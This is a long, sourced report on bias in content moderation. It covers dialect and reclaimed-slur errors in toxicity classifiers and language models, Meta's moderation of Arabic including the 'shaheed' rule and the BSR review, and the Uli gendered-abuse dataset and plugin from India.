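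The experiment is a better test because the groups rated the same tweets, so differences in content cannot explain the differences in their ratings. When asked whether a tweet was offensive to anyone, annotators given information about dialect answered "yes" about 22% less often than the control group, and those given information about race did so about 29% less often. At least that share of the control group's "yes" answers depended on what annotators knew or believed about the speaker.

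The rest may reflect content that nearly everyone finds offensive, or norms that a short note cannot change. The published results don't show how the notes affected ratings of white-aligned tweets, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap between dialects the notes closed. The sceptic could be right about part of the difference, but not all of it. The lower ratings aren't necessarily correct either, since some annotators may have started excusing real abuse. Checking this would require AAE speakers to label the same tweets.

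### Annotators' beliefs and standard English

Prejudice is an obvious explanation for the harsher ratings. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Annotators with Attitudes* by asking 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The higher annotators scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found anti-Black posts (r = −0.51).

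Annotators' racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with calling African American English (AAE) posts racist and no significant correlation with finding them offensive. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In a second study, 173 people rated parts of a set of 571 posts, some of them vulgar. Conservative annotators found AAE posts somewhat more offensive than liberal annotators did, and the difference in their ratings of racism was much larger for posts with the *-a* form of the n-word.

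Removing prejudiced annotators would therefore help a classifier catch racist abuse but might do little to stop it from flagging harmless AAE. Choosing annotators by race alone might not help much either. Davidson and colleagues found that even a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists still classified tweets from the AAE group as sexist almost twice as often as tweets from the other group, though the rates were only 2.3% and 1.2%.

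A broader explanation is standard-language ideology, the belief that one variety of a language is correct and that others are careless or improper versions of it. People can hold this belief without disliking the speakers. Speakers of the other varieties often learn it at school too, which would explain why annotators of different races gave similar ratings. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) summarises a stronger version, the theory of the "white listening subject". In this theory, listeners hear Black speakers' speech as improper even when it follows the rules of standard English, so switching to the standard protects them only partly.

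The direct evidence that a belief in one correct English shapes annotators' ratings is mixed. In the 2021 study, people who held this belief found swearing slightly more offensive, but their ratings of AAE were not significantly different from other people's. Perspective's scores for AAE posts did match their racism ratings more closely than those of other annotators. The weak correlations make the theory hard to confirm, but they don't refute it, because a survey of individual differences will not detect a norm well if almost everyone shares it.

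The word "bias" can hide these distinctions. According to Sabadin, Harding and Kingston's *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Blodgett and colleagues' *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) criticised research on bias in language technology because it was often vague about what the harm was and who suffered it. The harm may be a deleted post, or a system that ranks a community's everyday speech as obscene even when nobody deletes anything, but a correlation between dialect and labels does not harm anyone by itself. If a platform raised its threshold for everyone, it would delete fewer harmless AAE posts but still score them as ruder than their mainstream equivalents. It would also miss more abuse aimed at AAE speakers.

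### Slurs as in-group address

A community reclaims a slur when its members start using the word for themselves, with pride or affection. "Queer" is now a neutral or proud label for many people. The *-a* form of the n-word is often a form of address between Black friends, much like "bro". Sap and colleagues entered "What's up, bro!" into Perspective and got a toxicity score of 7%. An AAE version of the greeting, with the n-word in place of "bro", scored 90%.

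Reclaimed slurs are harder for classifiers than ordinary swearing. HateCheck, an English test suite from 2021, includes harmless examples of both. Sabadin and colleagues report that four systems of that time classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs right. Training data contain plenty of posts like "that's a great fucking idea", but far fewer that use a slur in a friendly way.

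Black annotators also disagree with one another, so a classifier has no single community view to learn. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, six Black annotators read 100 posts with the n-word and judged whether it was reclaimed in each post, assuming its author was Black. They agreed no more often than chance. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first if the author was Black and then if the author was not. In effect, Perspective scored the posts as if their authors were not Black. Its scores differed from the share of annotators who would want a post reported by an average of 0.14 for a non-Black author, compared with 0.42 for a Black author.

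Six people recruited largely through a network of AI researchers cannot represent Black Americans, but the comparison shows that the same words can require different decisions. A system that receives only the text cannot distinguish between those cases.

### Why debiasing only partly worked

Developers first tried to reduce bias by stopping classifiers from reacting to identity words, because an early version of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Removing or neutralising such words does little to reduce dialect bias, because an AAE tweet may not name any group and the correlations in the training data did not depend on any single word. Removing reclaimed slurs as well would reduce false positives on friendly greetings, but it would also hide the most important evidence in a racist attack.

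Another approach changes the training rather than the text. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, in which one part of the model predicts toxicity and another predicts dialect from the same internal numbers. Training adjusts those numbers so that they remain useful for predicting toxicity but become less useful for predicting dialect. The method substantially reduced false positives on AAE with little loss of accuracy.

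Accuracy is a poor guide here, however, because a model that correctly does not flag a friendly greeting loses accuracy if annotators marked the greeting as offensive. Training can also only partly separate dialect from toxicity, because the n-word is evidence of AAE in one post and of abuse in another.

Correcting the labels addresses the cause more directly. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes a method in which researchers used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English and used the rewrites to correct the tweets' labels. This could fix the label on a harmless sentence that was marked toxic only because of its grammar. But it makes mainstream English the standard for judging the original, and a translation may turn a slur into "bro" when the writer meant it as an insult. Translating Tamil-English posts before moderating them has the same weakness.

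### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The datasets and classifiers in the 2019 studies are old, but newer systems still show the gap. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a classifier from the company behind Detoxify, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in mainstream English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for mainstream English. The median for AAE was about 0.05, so an ordinary threshold would not flag most of these tweets. Ghimire treated every tweet as harmless, so some apparent false positives were probably correct.

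Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, avoided that problem by writing the same 20 messages in both varieties. Of 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 18 called the AAE versions toxic more often. The average difference was 9 percentage points. The AAE versions differed in grammar and spelling, such as *ain't* and a missing *is*, so reclaimed slurs cannot explain the result. Developers now often use language models as annotators, so this matters for training data too.

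Törnberg created the AAE messages by applying a list of dialect features, and artificial dialect may exaggerate the effect. Mire and colleagues found signs of this in 17 reward models, which score possible answers while developers train a chatbot. All 17 gave higher scores to mainstream texts than to versions that a program had converted into AAE. For texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored AAE higher. The two sets of texts also differed in other ways, so artificial wording may not be the only reason the results differed.

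Törnberg also tested the idea that listeners react to the speaker's race and not only to the dialect. The models read descriptions of people, written in standard English, with only the name changed. In 18 of 19 models, Black names raised the share of "aggressive" answers, but by an average of only 1.2 points. Dialect raised the share of "angry" answers by 15.3 points. The two results come from different questions about different texts, but they suggest that dialect affects these models far more than a name does.

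*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how eight language models and guardrails handle reclaimed slurs, using the 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. Community annotators had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only two systems did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, a guardrail for chatbot requests, flagged every reclaimed post. The systems' agreement with the community's majority was lowest for the n-word, where it was usually below chance.

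That last result is weaker evidence against the systems than it appears. If the annotators agreed only at chance level about the n-word, their majority label is close to arbitrary, and no system could match it reliably. The annotators also assumed that the post's author belonged to the group, but only the longer prompt included this assumption for the models, so some of the improvement may have come from it rather than from the definitions. A sentence allowing reclaimed language lowered the scores that ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail, gave to both reclaimed and derogatory posts, so the model made fewer false positives mainly by becoming more lenient. Most of the eight systems date from 2024, and current models may do better.

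Safety systems do not always penalise AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that phrasing requests in AAE almost eliminated refusals in two open-weight chatbots, while stating that the user was Black increased them. Many developers would not know which way their own system errs. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) reports that, in a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection, only 36% fully reported any analysis of fairness or bias.

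### From dialect to bilingual text

Annotators' norms probably enter a classifier in much the same way when the text is bilingual. If annotators read friendly Hinglish swearing as abuse, a model trained on their labels will learn that judgement. A note about how friends use a word could help these annotators too, as long as they understand the rest of the post.

Unlike Hindi or Tamil, AAE is mostly readable to annotators who know only mainstream English. They recognise *ass* but misjudge how it is used, so their mistakes tend to be false positives. An annotator who doesn't recognise a romanized Hindi insult may mark the post harmless, which produces a false negative. Detoxify's errors on Hinglish posts follow the same pattern.

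Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled the Founta set were in Venezuela, and that nobody had considered whether they understood English well enough. Some of the harsh labels on AAE may therefore have come from workers who were guessing.

For bilingual text, the experiment with dialect labels would also need annotators fluent in both languages. Someone who reads no Hindi cannot tell whether *kamini* ("mean woman") is an insult or a tease, even when told the post is in Hinglish, so any change in their ratings would only reflect different guesses. With fluent annotators, researchers could vary what the annotators know about the writer and the audience, and measure how much of the disagreement comes from norms.

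## Arabic on Meta's platforms: mixed dialects and rules written elsewhere

Fluency is harder to define for Arabic than for Hindi, because a native speaker from one country may misread an everyday post from another. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderates the whole Arabic-speaking world under one set of rules. Outside reviews of its moderation offer a rare view of a large company's system in use, but they include few of the error rates that researchers publish for their own classifiers.

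### Several kinds of Arabic in one post

More than 400 million people in 22 countries speak Arabic. Children learn a local dialect at home and Modern Standard Arabic at school, and adults use the standard for news, official documents and formal speeches. Moving between the two counts as code-switching. For example, a politician might state a principle in Modern Standard Arabic and then explain it in dialect to sound closer to the audience.

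Arabic dialects can differ even in everyday words. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) gives the example of *qar'a*, which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. The study covers Algeria, Tunisia and Morocco, part of the Maghreb, where people also mix Arabic with French. Switching into French can suggest education or formality, much as English did on the Nairobi bus, but it may also recall colonial rule.

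Many people type Arabic in Latin letters, a style called Arabizi, and use numerals for sounds that have no Latin letter. An Algerian might write *Rani f la gare, 3ayetli* ("I'm at the station, call me"). *La gare* is French, the rest is Algerian Arabic, and the 3 stands for a consonant made in the throat. Arabizi developed partly because early devices and websites did not support Arabic script. Like romanized Hindi, it has no fixed spelling, so software has to identify both the word and its language.

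### The BSR review

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a war between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Palestinians complained that Meta was removing their posts. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review some of its moderation decisions, called for an outside inquiry. Meta commissioned one from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy, which published its findings in September 2022.

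| May 2021 | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| More common problem | Wrongful removals and penalties | Harmful posts left up |
| Classifier for hostile speech | Yes | No |
| Automatic detection of possible violations | Much higher | Much lower |
| Reviewers | Too few for the surge in cases, and possibly unfamiliar with the dialect | Too few, after Hebrew speakers had left in the preceding weeks |

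Both kinds of error occurred in both languages. BSR found no sign that Meta or its staff intended to harm either group, but concluded that its policies and practices had hurt Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users more. A wrongful removal also left a "strike" on the user's account. Strikes reduced how many people saw a user's posts, and they stayed in place if the user did not appeal.

BSR's evidence came from interviews, individual cases and Meta's internal data. BSR did not publish the internal data, which it judged too unreliable for formal disclosure, so readers cannot calculate false positive rates. It compared over-enforcement per user but had no figures for how often people broke the rules in each language.

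BSR's finding is good evidence of an unequal burden, but weaker evidence that the Arabic classifier was worse at its task, because people who mention Hamas more often will lose more posts even if the system is equally accurate in both languages. Suppose 1,000 Arabic speakers write 500 harmless posts that mention Hamas, and 1,000 Hebrew speakers write 50. If a system wrongly removes 4% of such posts in either language, the Arabic speakers lose 20 and the Hebrew speakers lose 2.

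BSR suspected that Meta's Arabic classifier performed worse on Palestinian Arabic. Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect, and their mistakes would then have entered the classifier's training data. Annotators' misreadings of African American English reach classifiers in the same way. But BSR listed poor routing and classifier error as possible, unproven causes for Meta to investigate.

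One of the best-known mistakes came from a list of blocked hashtags, so a better dialect classifier would not have prevented it. A worker at an outsourcing firm added #AlAqsa to the list after taking the term from a US Treasury list that included an armed group called the Al Aqsa Brigade. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

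The review compared Arabic with Hebrew but did not examine posts that mixed them, though Palestinian citizens of Israel often write such posts. In 2021, Meta had a hostile speech classifier for only one of the two languages, so part of a mixed post could have been in the language without one.

### What Meta did in response

In its final progress report, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Those 16 include four things Meta said it was already doing before the review, as well as some recommendations it had agreed to carry out only in part. Meta dropped a plan to track attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, citing limited resources.

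BSR asked Meta to consider a classifier designed for particular Arabic dialects. Meta decided instead to add software that identifies a post's dialect (Meta, 2023). In November 2024 it began using a system that sends each post first to the moderators most likely to understand its dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but did not publish error rates from before and after the change. It also did not say how the system handles Arabizi or sentences that are half French, where the dialect is hardest to identify.

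Meta also launched a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. But according to the Middle East Institute, the company admitted internally soon after the Hamas-led attacks of October 7, 2023 that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data. A press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre described internal documents that showed no measure of "policy precision" for Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several ways to check accuracy, including audits by Hebrew speakers.

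### The rule on "shaheed"

The Arabic word *shaheed* comes from a root that means bearing witness. People often translate it as "martyr", but speakers also use it for someone who dies in an accident, natural disaster, war or attack. New Zealand's government called the victims of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings *shuhada*, the plural. The word is also a personal name, and speakers of Urdu and many other languages have borrowed the word. A Pakistani reporter who uses it in Urdu is using an ordinary Urdu word, not switching into Arabic.

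Meta keeps a secret list of people and organisations it has "designated" as dangerous, based partly on US government lists. It banned praise of them and treated "shaheed", including its borrowed forms, as praise whenever the word referred to someone on the list. The usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply, and each violation brought a severe strike. People could still use the word about anyone else.

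When Meta (2023) asked the Oversight Board for advice, it explained that it had classed "shaheed" as praise because the English word "martyr" usually has positive connotations, though it acknowledged that no English word is a direct equivalent. Meta estimated that "shaheed" led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, but it based this on the impressions of staff and reviewers, not a statistical count. The company had reconsidered the rule in 2020, after consulting 44 outside people and organisations, but had not agreed on a replacement.

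In March 2024, the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* called the ban disproportionate. The Board recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack Meta had designated. It said the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation should apply even then.

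A minority of the Board disagreed. Some of them wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others thought there was too little evidence about the harm and the wrongful removals to justify loosening the rule. The majority had no better data on violence, but it gave more weight to the known damage to ordinary speech and noted that Meta would still ban glorification of terrorists.

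The Board also commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts from after October 7, 2023, and only two supported Hamas. The study shows that harmless uses of the word are common, but it could not include the posts in dispute because Meta had already deleted them.

In July 2024, Meta accepted the recommended rule in full (Meta, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, 2024). Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that the Board's data team later found a 19.5% increase in daily posts containing the word, among posts with over 50,000 views. The increase is consistent with fewer removals, but news about the war could also have contributed. The figure excludes the much larger number of posts with fewer views.

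### Errors of the classifier and errors of the rule

The examples below are adapted from the Board's opinion.

| Post | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| A family calls a relative killed in an attack *shaheed* and condemns the designated attackers | Allow | Allow |
| A resident complains about a road named after a designated person, using the word in the road's name | Remove | Allow |
| A newspaper reports a designated man's death, calls him *shaheed* and shows him with a rifle | Remove | Allow if it is clearly news reporting |
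| A supporter calls him *shaheed* and celebrates his attack as an achievement | Remove | Remove |

Removing the family's post would be a mistake under either rule. Before the change, though, Meta wanted complaints like the one about the road removed, so a perfect classifier would have removed all of them.

Accuracy measured against a bad rule can therefore be misleading. Suppose 1,000 harmless posts contain "shaheed", and 300 of them refer to designated people. The old rule required removing those 300, so a perfect classifier removes them all and an audit records no errors. A less accurate classifier misses 60 of the 300 and removes 35 of the other 700. The audit records 95 errors, but this classifier removes 275 harmless posts, 25 fewer than the perfect one.

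A bad rule can also create classifier errors. The Board argued that treating "shaheed" as a simple trigger discouraged attention to context and caused wrongful removals of posts about people who were not on the list. Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so they would have learned the old rule. Unless Meta relabelled those decisions after July 2024, the classifiers could keep penalising the word, and removals that were correct under the old rule would become false positives.

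Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement. They collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and asked ten Arab annotators to judge each one. In about 60% of the judgements, the annotator thought the post broke none of Facebook's rules, and in 71% the annotator thought Facebook should have left it up. So in at least 11% of the judgements, the annotator objected to the rule itself, because they thought the post broke it but should have stayed up.

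The 60% is harder to interpret. Some of it must reflect mistakes by software or reviewers, but the annotators could not see Meta's list of designated people or its internal instructions, so they might have called a post harmless when Meta's unpublished rules required its removal. Users also supplied the deleted posts, and people are more likely to share a removal they consider unfair. The study is good evidence of a gap between Facebook's decisions and these annotators' norms, but it does not give an error rate for Arabic as a whole.

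Meta's remaining rules still allow both problems. The company removes "unclear references" to designated people, so writers have to make the purpose of a post obvious. A critique in Just Security argues that the wording contradicts itself, because one passage requires removal and another only permits it. A reviewer who doesn't know the dialect will find more posts unclear, so a Tunisian joke about a militant could be removed even if its purpose were plain to every Tunisian reader.

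### Moderating the Maghreb

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, published the Maghrebi study. Elswah interviewed moderators and current and former staff from Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X, surveyed 111 users and held five focus groups. Companies assigned moderators posts from anywhere in the Arab world. They also recruited non-native annotators to label training data for the classifiers, so the labels could contain the same mistakes that moderators made.

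About 41% of the users surveyed said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. They were more likely to blame politics than a failure to understand their language. But users usually cannot see how a platform reached its decision, so their answers are better evidence of distrust than of why posts were removed or restricted. About half of those who had reported other people's posts were dissatisfied with the response. Some organised mass reporting to force platforms to remove harassment, a tactic that others could use against a harmless account.

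People also changed their writing to avoid moderation. Some dropped the dots that distinguish Arabic letters or added spaces inside words, even in a greeting such as "blessed Friday". Researchers and company staff told Elswah that this can work until developers retrain the software. These changes also leave the classifier with less standard text to learn from, and an Arabic speaker trying to avoid an unfair flag may look the same as someone hiding abuse.

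CDT's Tamil study, described earlier, found similar problems with reviewers. A larger share of its respondents reported removals, but neither study used a random sample, so the difference cannot show that Tamil speakers fare worse. CDT's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025) compares both studies with others on Quechua and Kiswahili, an East African language. The Kiswahili study describes an alternative, JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform that adapts its moderation to the few countries it serves. Adapting moderation this way is easier for a small regional service than for one with billions of users.

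### One standard or many

Farhana Shahid and colleagues describe these failures as colonial. For *Decolonizing Content Moderation* (2023), Shahid and Aditya Vashistha interviewed 19 Bangladeshis whom Facebook had penalised, and who saw the system as imposing Western norms and repeating older inequalities of power. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 experts who worked on detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. They argue that data is scarce partly because colonial governments suppressed local languages, and because companies now keep users' data to themselves, invest little in less profitable markets and build language tools around English.

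The argument about money is persuasive, but it does not depend on colonialism. Meta also lacked a Hebrew classifier in 2021, which a small market explains more simply. Colonial history also only partly explains the shortage of written Maghrebi Arabic, because governments after independence promoted standard Arabic in schools instead of the dialects.

Meta's list of dangerous organisations is stronger evidence for the critique. US law restricts support for groups that the US government designates as terrorist, and BSR found that these designations focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians could not praise some acts of their own authorities without breaking Meta's rules, while people elsewhere could praise their governments freely. More Arabic data or better dialect routing would not remove this difference.

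There is still a good case for a single global standard. Posts cross borders, and a company that applies different rules in each country has to decide which rules govern an argument between a Moroccan in Paris and a cousin in Casablanca. Shared rules are also easier to publish and audit. Most importantly, local rules may reflect the wishes of a government or a majority. Elswah found that TikTok adapts many of its policies to each region and that some Maghrebi users felt freer on TikTok. But the Guardian reported in 2019 that TikTok's local guidelines had banned content favourable to gay people, even in some countries where homosexuality had never been illegal. TikTok said it no longer used those guidelines.

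Much of the "shaheed" dispute did not require a choice between the two. Meta could ban the glorification of terrorist violence everywhere and ask speakers of each language which words glorify it. The Board's recommendation takes roughly this approach, with one rule for all countries and more attention to meaning. It would not settle who belongs on the list, because that is a political disagreement that better translation can't resolve.

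### What the Board's cases can show

The Board's decisions are too few to rule out unequal treatment of English and other languages. *Platform Oversight in Practice* (Chala, 2026) analysed 147 of them from 2020 to 2025. Among 72 fully reviewed cases with a clear result, the Board overturned Meta's decision in 64% of those classed as English and 73% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real gap of 20 points.

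Language did appear to affect procedure. After the Board raised a case, Meta reversed its own decision, avoiding a full review, in 49% of the cases classed as English and 28% of the others. A quick reversal helps the user, but a full review, though slower, produces detailed reasons and can change a rule.

The way Chala classified cases by language makes this result doubtful. Only 18 cases were known to be in English, and Chala grouped them with another 75 that had no stated language. Decisions that follow a quick reversal tend to be short. If they are also less likely to state the language, this grouping alone could produce the difference. Chala's 17 multilingual cases are also not a sample of code-switched posts, since a case can cover several posts in different languages.

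The Board also chooses which appeals to hear and favours difficult or important ones, so its overturn rate is weak evidence about ordinary moderation. If Meta wrongly removed 1% of English posts and 10% of Arabic ones, the Board could still overturn the same share of the cases it selected in each language.

### After the 2025 cut in automatic enforcement

In January 2025, Meta announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that its software would stop looking for less severe violations and that the company would usually wait for a user to report them. It would still search automatically for serious harms, including terrorism. Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, but that figure does not cover the Maghreb or the Palestinian territories.

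The change probably reduced false positives for ordinary insults in Arabic, because the software now examines fewer of them. But the software still searches for terrorism-related content, where wrongful removals had hurt Palestinians most. If Meta treats most hostile speech as less severe, the change also reduced use of the Hebrew classifier that BSR had asked for. More abuse would then stay up until someone reported it, and many Maghrebi users already doubted that reporting worked.

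By late 2026, Meta had removed the worst feature of its "shaheed" rule and had a system for routing posts by dialect. It is much less clear whether Arabic speakers now face fewer errors. The Board had asked Meta to publish classifier results that people could compare across languages, but Meta declined. Meta also planned no further progress reports on the BSR recommendations after the one in 2025.

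The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for their automated moderation, broken down by the official languages of member states. Those languages include French and Maltese, which descends from a form of Arabic, but not Arabic itself, although millions of people in the EU speak it.

A mixed post has no obvious place in such a report. A company might count *Rani f la gare, 3ayetli* as French, assign it to another language or leave it out. Suppose it counts 2,000 mixed posts among 100,000 harmless "French" ones, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the purely French posts and 10% of the mixed ones. The reported false positive rate would be 1.18%, so readers would see almost no sign of the problem. A separate figure for mixed text would show it, but the law does not require one.

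The law also lets companies largely choose how they measure accuracy. If they count only the removals they reverse on appeal, they miss abuse that stayed up and wrongful removals that nobody appealed. If they check decisions against their own rules, removing a complaint about a road named after a *shaheed* would have counted as correct at Meta until 2024.

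## Uli: abuse labelled by the Indian activists and researchers who face it

Uli, Tamil for "chisel", is a free browser plugin that hides abusive words on a reader's screen. Two Indian organisations, Tattle Civic Tech and the Centre for Internet and Society, began building it in 2021 for women and LGBTQIA+ people who faced abuse on Twitter. The Uli team asked people who had experienced or responded to abuse to help define it and then label posts in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, whereas in Nigeria native speakers had mostly applied rules written by researchers. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the 23,266 labelled posts that resulted.

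### From interviews to three questions

Between July and October 2021, the team held interviews and focus groups on Zoom with more than thirty activists and researchers who worked on gender and minority rights in South Asia. The participants wanted the tool to catch abuse that platforms' rules allowed. They did not worry about excessive moderation, and thought it acceptable for the tool to hide too much of some kinds of content, such as hate speech.

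This tolerance makes sense for a plugin. If Uli wrongly hides a joke, one reader misses it and the writer loses nothing. But the team published the labelled posts under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. If a platform trained a classifier on them and used it to delete posts, writers would lose posts that it wrongly flagged as abuse.

In *…the tool is under development…*, Cheshta Arora (2023) recalls that the team ended one three-hour slur-collection workshop half an hour early after long silences. Participants doubted that a machine could tell a hostile slur from a reclaimed or casual one. After that, the team worked with smaller groups.

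Four researchers on the team, all of whom identified as marginalised genders, then spent three months labelling small batches of posts. They started with many categories, including sarcasm, threats and body shaming, and reduced them to asking whether a post was gendered abuse and whether it was explicit or aggressive. Once their agreement score passed 0.3, a low threshold, they brought in activists and researchers from outside the team. They wrote the guidelines in English and translated them into Hindi and Tamil, and speakers of each language chose the examples.

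The new annotators practised in pairs. Each pair labelled a hundred posts, discussed their disagreements, and repeated the exercise two or three times. Some disagreements came from misreading the guidelines. Others arose because the team had removed usernames, so each annotator had to imagine who was talking to whom. The team therefore split the first question in two, which left three:

1. Is the post gendered abuse when it is not directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality?
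2. Is it gendered abuse when it is directed at such a person?
3. Is it explicit or aggressive, even as a joke?

The first question was meant for outright misogyny, such as a claim that women are unfit for public life. The second was broader, because the annotators counted any hate speech aimed at a woman or an LGBTQIA+ person as gendered abuse. Cheshta Arora writes that annotators could mark "you are cute" as creepy under the second question, but not "good morning".

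On this reading, a post that is abusive under the first question should nearly always be abusive under the second too. But the final list of questions in the dataset paper swaps the two explanations, and some annotators may also have been confused. According to the paper's appendix, annotators answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second 5,956 times, as expected. They gave the opposite answers 1,035 times, and two people gave 646 of these. A majority vote would count this as disagreement about the posts, when it may reflect a different understanding of the questions.

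### How far the annotators agreed

The team collected about 1.3 million tweets from 2018 to 2021. They searched for slurs that participants had supplied, and gathered posts by known abusers and replies to prominent women. Most of these tweets were not abusive, so the team scored them with existing classifiers and sampled across the range of scores. Some of those classifiers were trained on datasets with doubtful labels, collected by Bohra's and Founta's teams. The participants therefore had more control over the labels than over which posts they saw.

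Twitter's software tagged each tweet with a language. Some activists had asked the team to treat Indian English as a separate language, partly because it includes code-mixing and words from other Indian languages in Latin letters. A tweet that was half English and half romanized Hindi could go into either the English or the Hindi set, depending on Twitter's tag. If the software mistagged it as a third language, it would have gone into neither. The annotators did not record which posts were mixed.

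The team invited annotators from among the activists, journalists and community figures it already knew. Sixteen of the twenty people who started stayed to the end, six working in Hindi and five each in English and Tamil. At least a third came from Muslim or Dalit backgrounds (Dalits belong to castes that others once treated as "untouchable"). Most lived in large cities. All but one, who asked to remain anonymous, are named as co-authors of the paper.

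They worked from March to July 2022. About 80% of the posts had one annotator, and the rest had two to six. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. The F1 scores are macro averages for the better of two language models that the team trained on the posts with one annotator and tested on the posts with two or more.

| | English: agreement | English: F1 | Hindi: agreement | Hindi: F1 | Tamil: agreement | Tamil: F1 |
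|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse when not directed at a marginalised person | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Abuse when directed at one | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Explicit or aggressive | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

In all three languages, agreement was lowest on the second question, which came closest to the participants' own idea of gendered abuse. Their shared experience of abuse did not give them a single standard. Individual annotators were not always consistent either. The team mistakenly sent a few posts to the same people more than once, and for five of those posts the annotators changed their answers every time.

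The Tamil results may be better because the posts were easier. Half of the English and Hindi posts came from the middle of the score range, where the existing classifiers were unsure. For Tamil, the team had fewer posts to choose from, so it took 4,000 with scores up to 0.5 and 4,000 with higher scores.

None of these scores covers mixed-language posts separately, so they don't measure how often the models misread code-switching. The three questions could be used to test this. A post that annotators marked as explicit, but not as abusive under either of the first two questions, is likely to be casual or friendly swearing, which English tools tend to flag. Arora and colleagues give no error rate for such posts, but they released every annotator's answers, so other researchers could calculate one after marking which posts mix languages.

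### The plugin and its users

Uli's basic feature compares the words on the screen with a list of slurs. According to Tattle's *Privacy Preserving Features of Uli* (2022), the comparison runs inside the browser and also finds approximate matches by Levenshtein distance, the number of letters one must add, remove or change to turn one word into another. Approximate matching helps with the variable spelling of romanized text, but it can also hide harmless words. *Kamini* ("mean woman") is two changes away from *kameeni*, another spelling of the same word, but also from *kahani* ("story"), so a tool that allowed two changes would hide both.

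Word lists also fail when a word's meaning depends on context. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested misogyny detection on artificial Hindi-English posts and found that systems relying on word lists wrongly flagged posts that condemned abuse. Lists can also miss abuse. Prabhakar (2022), in *Why We Built Uli's Redaction of Slurs Feature*, notes that abusers use misspellings and words that sound like slurs. In a bilingual community, the substitute can be an ordinary English word that sounds like a Hindi or Tamil insult. Adding that word to the list catches the abuse but also hides innocent uses of the word.

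At first, users could also choose to send tweets to Tattle's server, where a classifier checked them for gendered abuse. Many of the activists had cared less about the classifier than the developers did. One adviser wanted simple filtering and a way to save abusive posts as evidence for complaints. Cheshta Arora writes that the team kept working on machine learning partly because it had promised its funders it would.

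Tattle has since put more effort into the slur list and teaching. By 2024 the list had more than 650 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with notes on how severe each word was and whether people used it casually. Kaustubha (2025), in *Tech Developments on Uli-2025*, describes a feature that shows these notes when a reader points at a slur. Users can also suggest slurs and keep a personal list of words to hide.

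Few people appear to use the plugin. The tracking site Extension Auditor showed 55 Chrome users in August 2026, and Firefox Add-ons' *uli* page showed nine users a year earlier. The Chrome Web Store's *uli* listing dates the last update to May 2025. The workshops have reached far more people. Tattle's *What is Uli* (March 2026) reported over 500 participants in six months at schools, colleges and other organisations, where young people discussed whom particular slurs hurt and learned how to report abuse. Tattle was also redesigning the website and trying to make Uli work better on phones.

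### Fact-checkers who chose the posts

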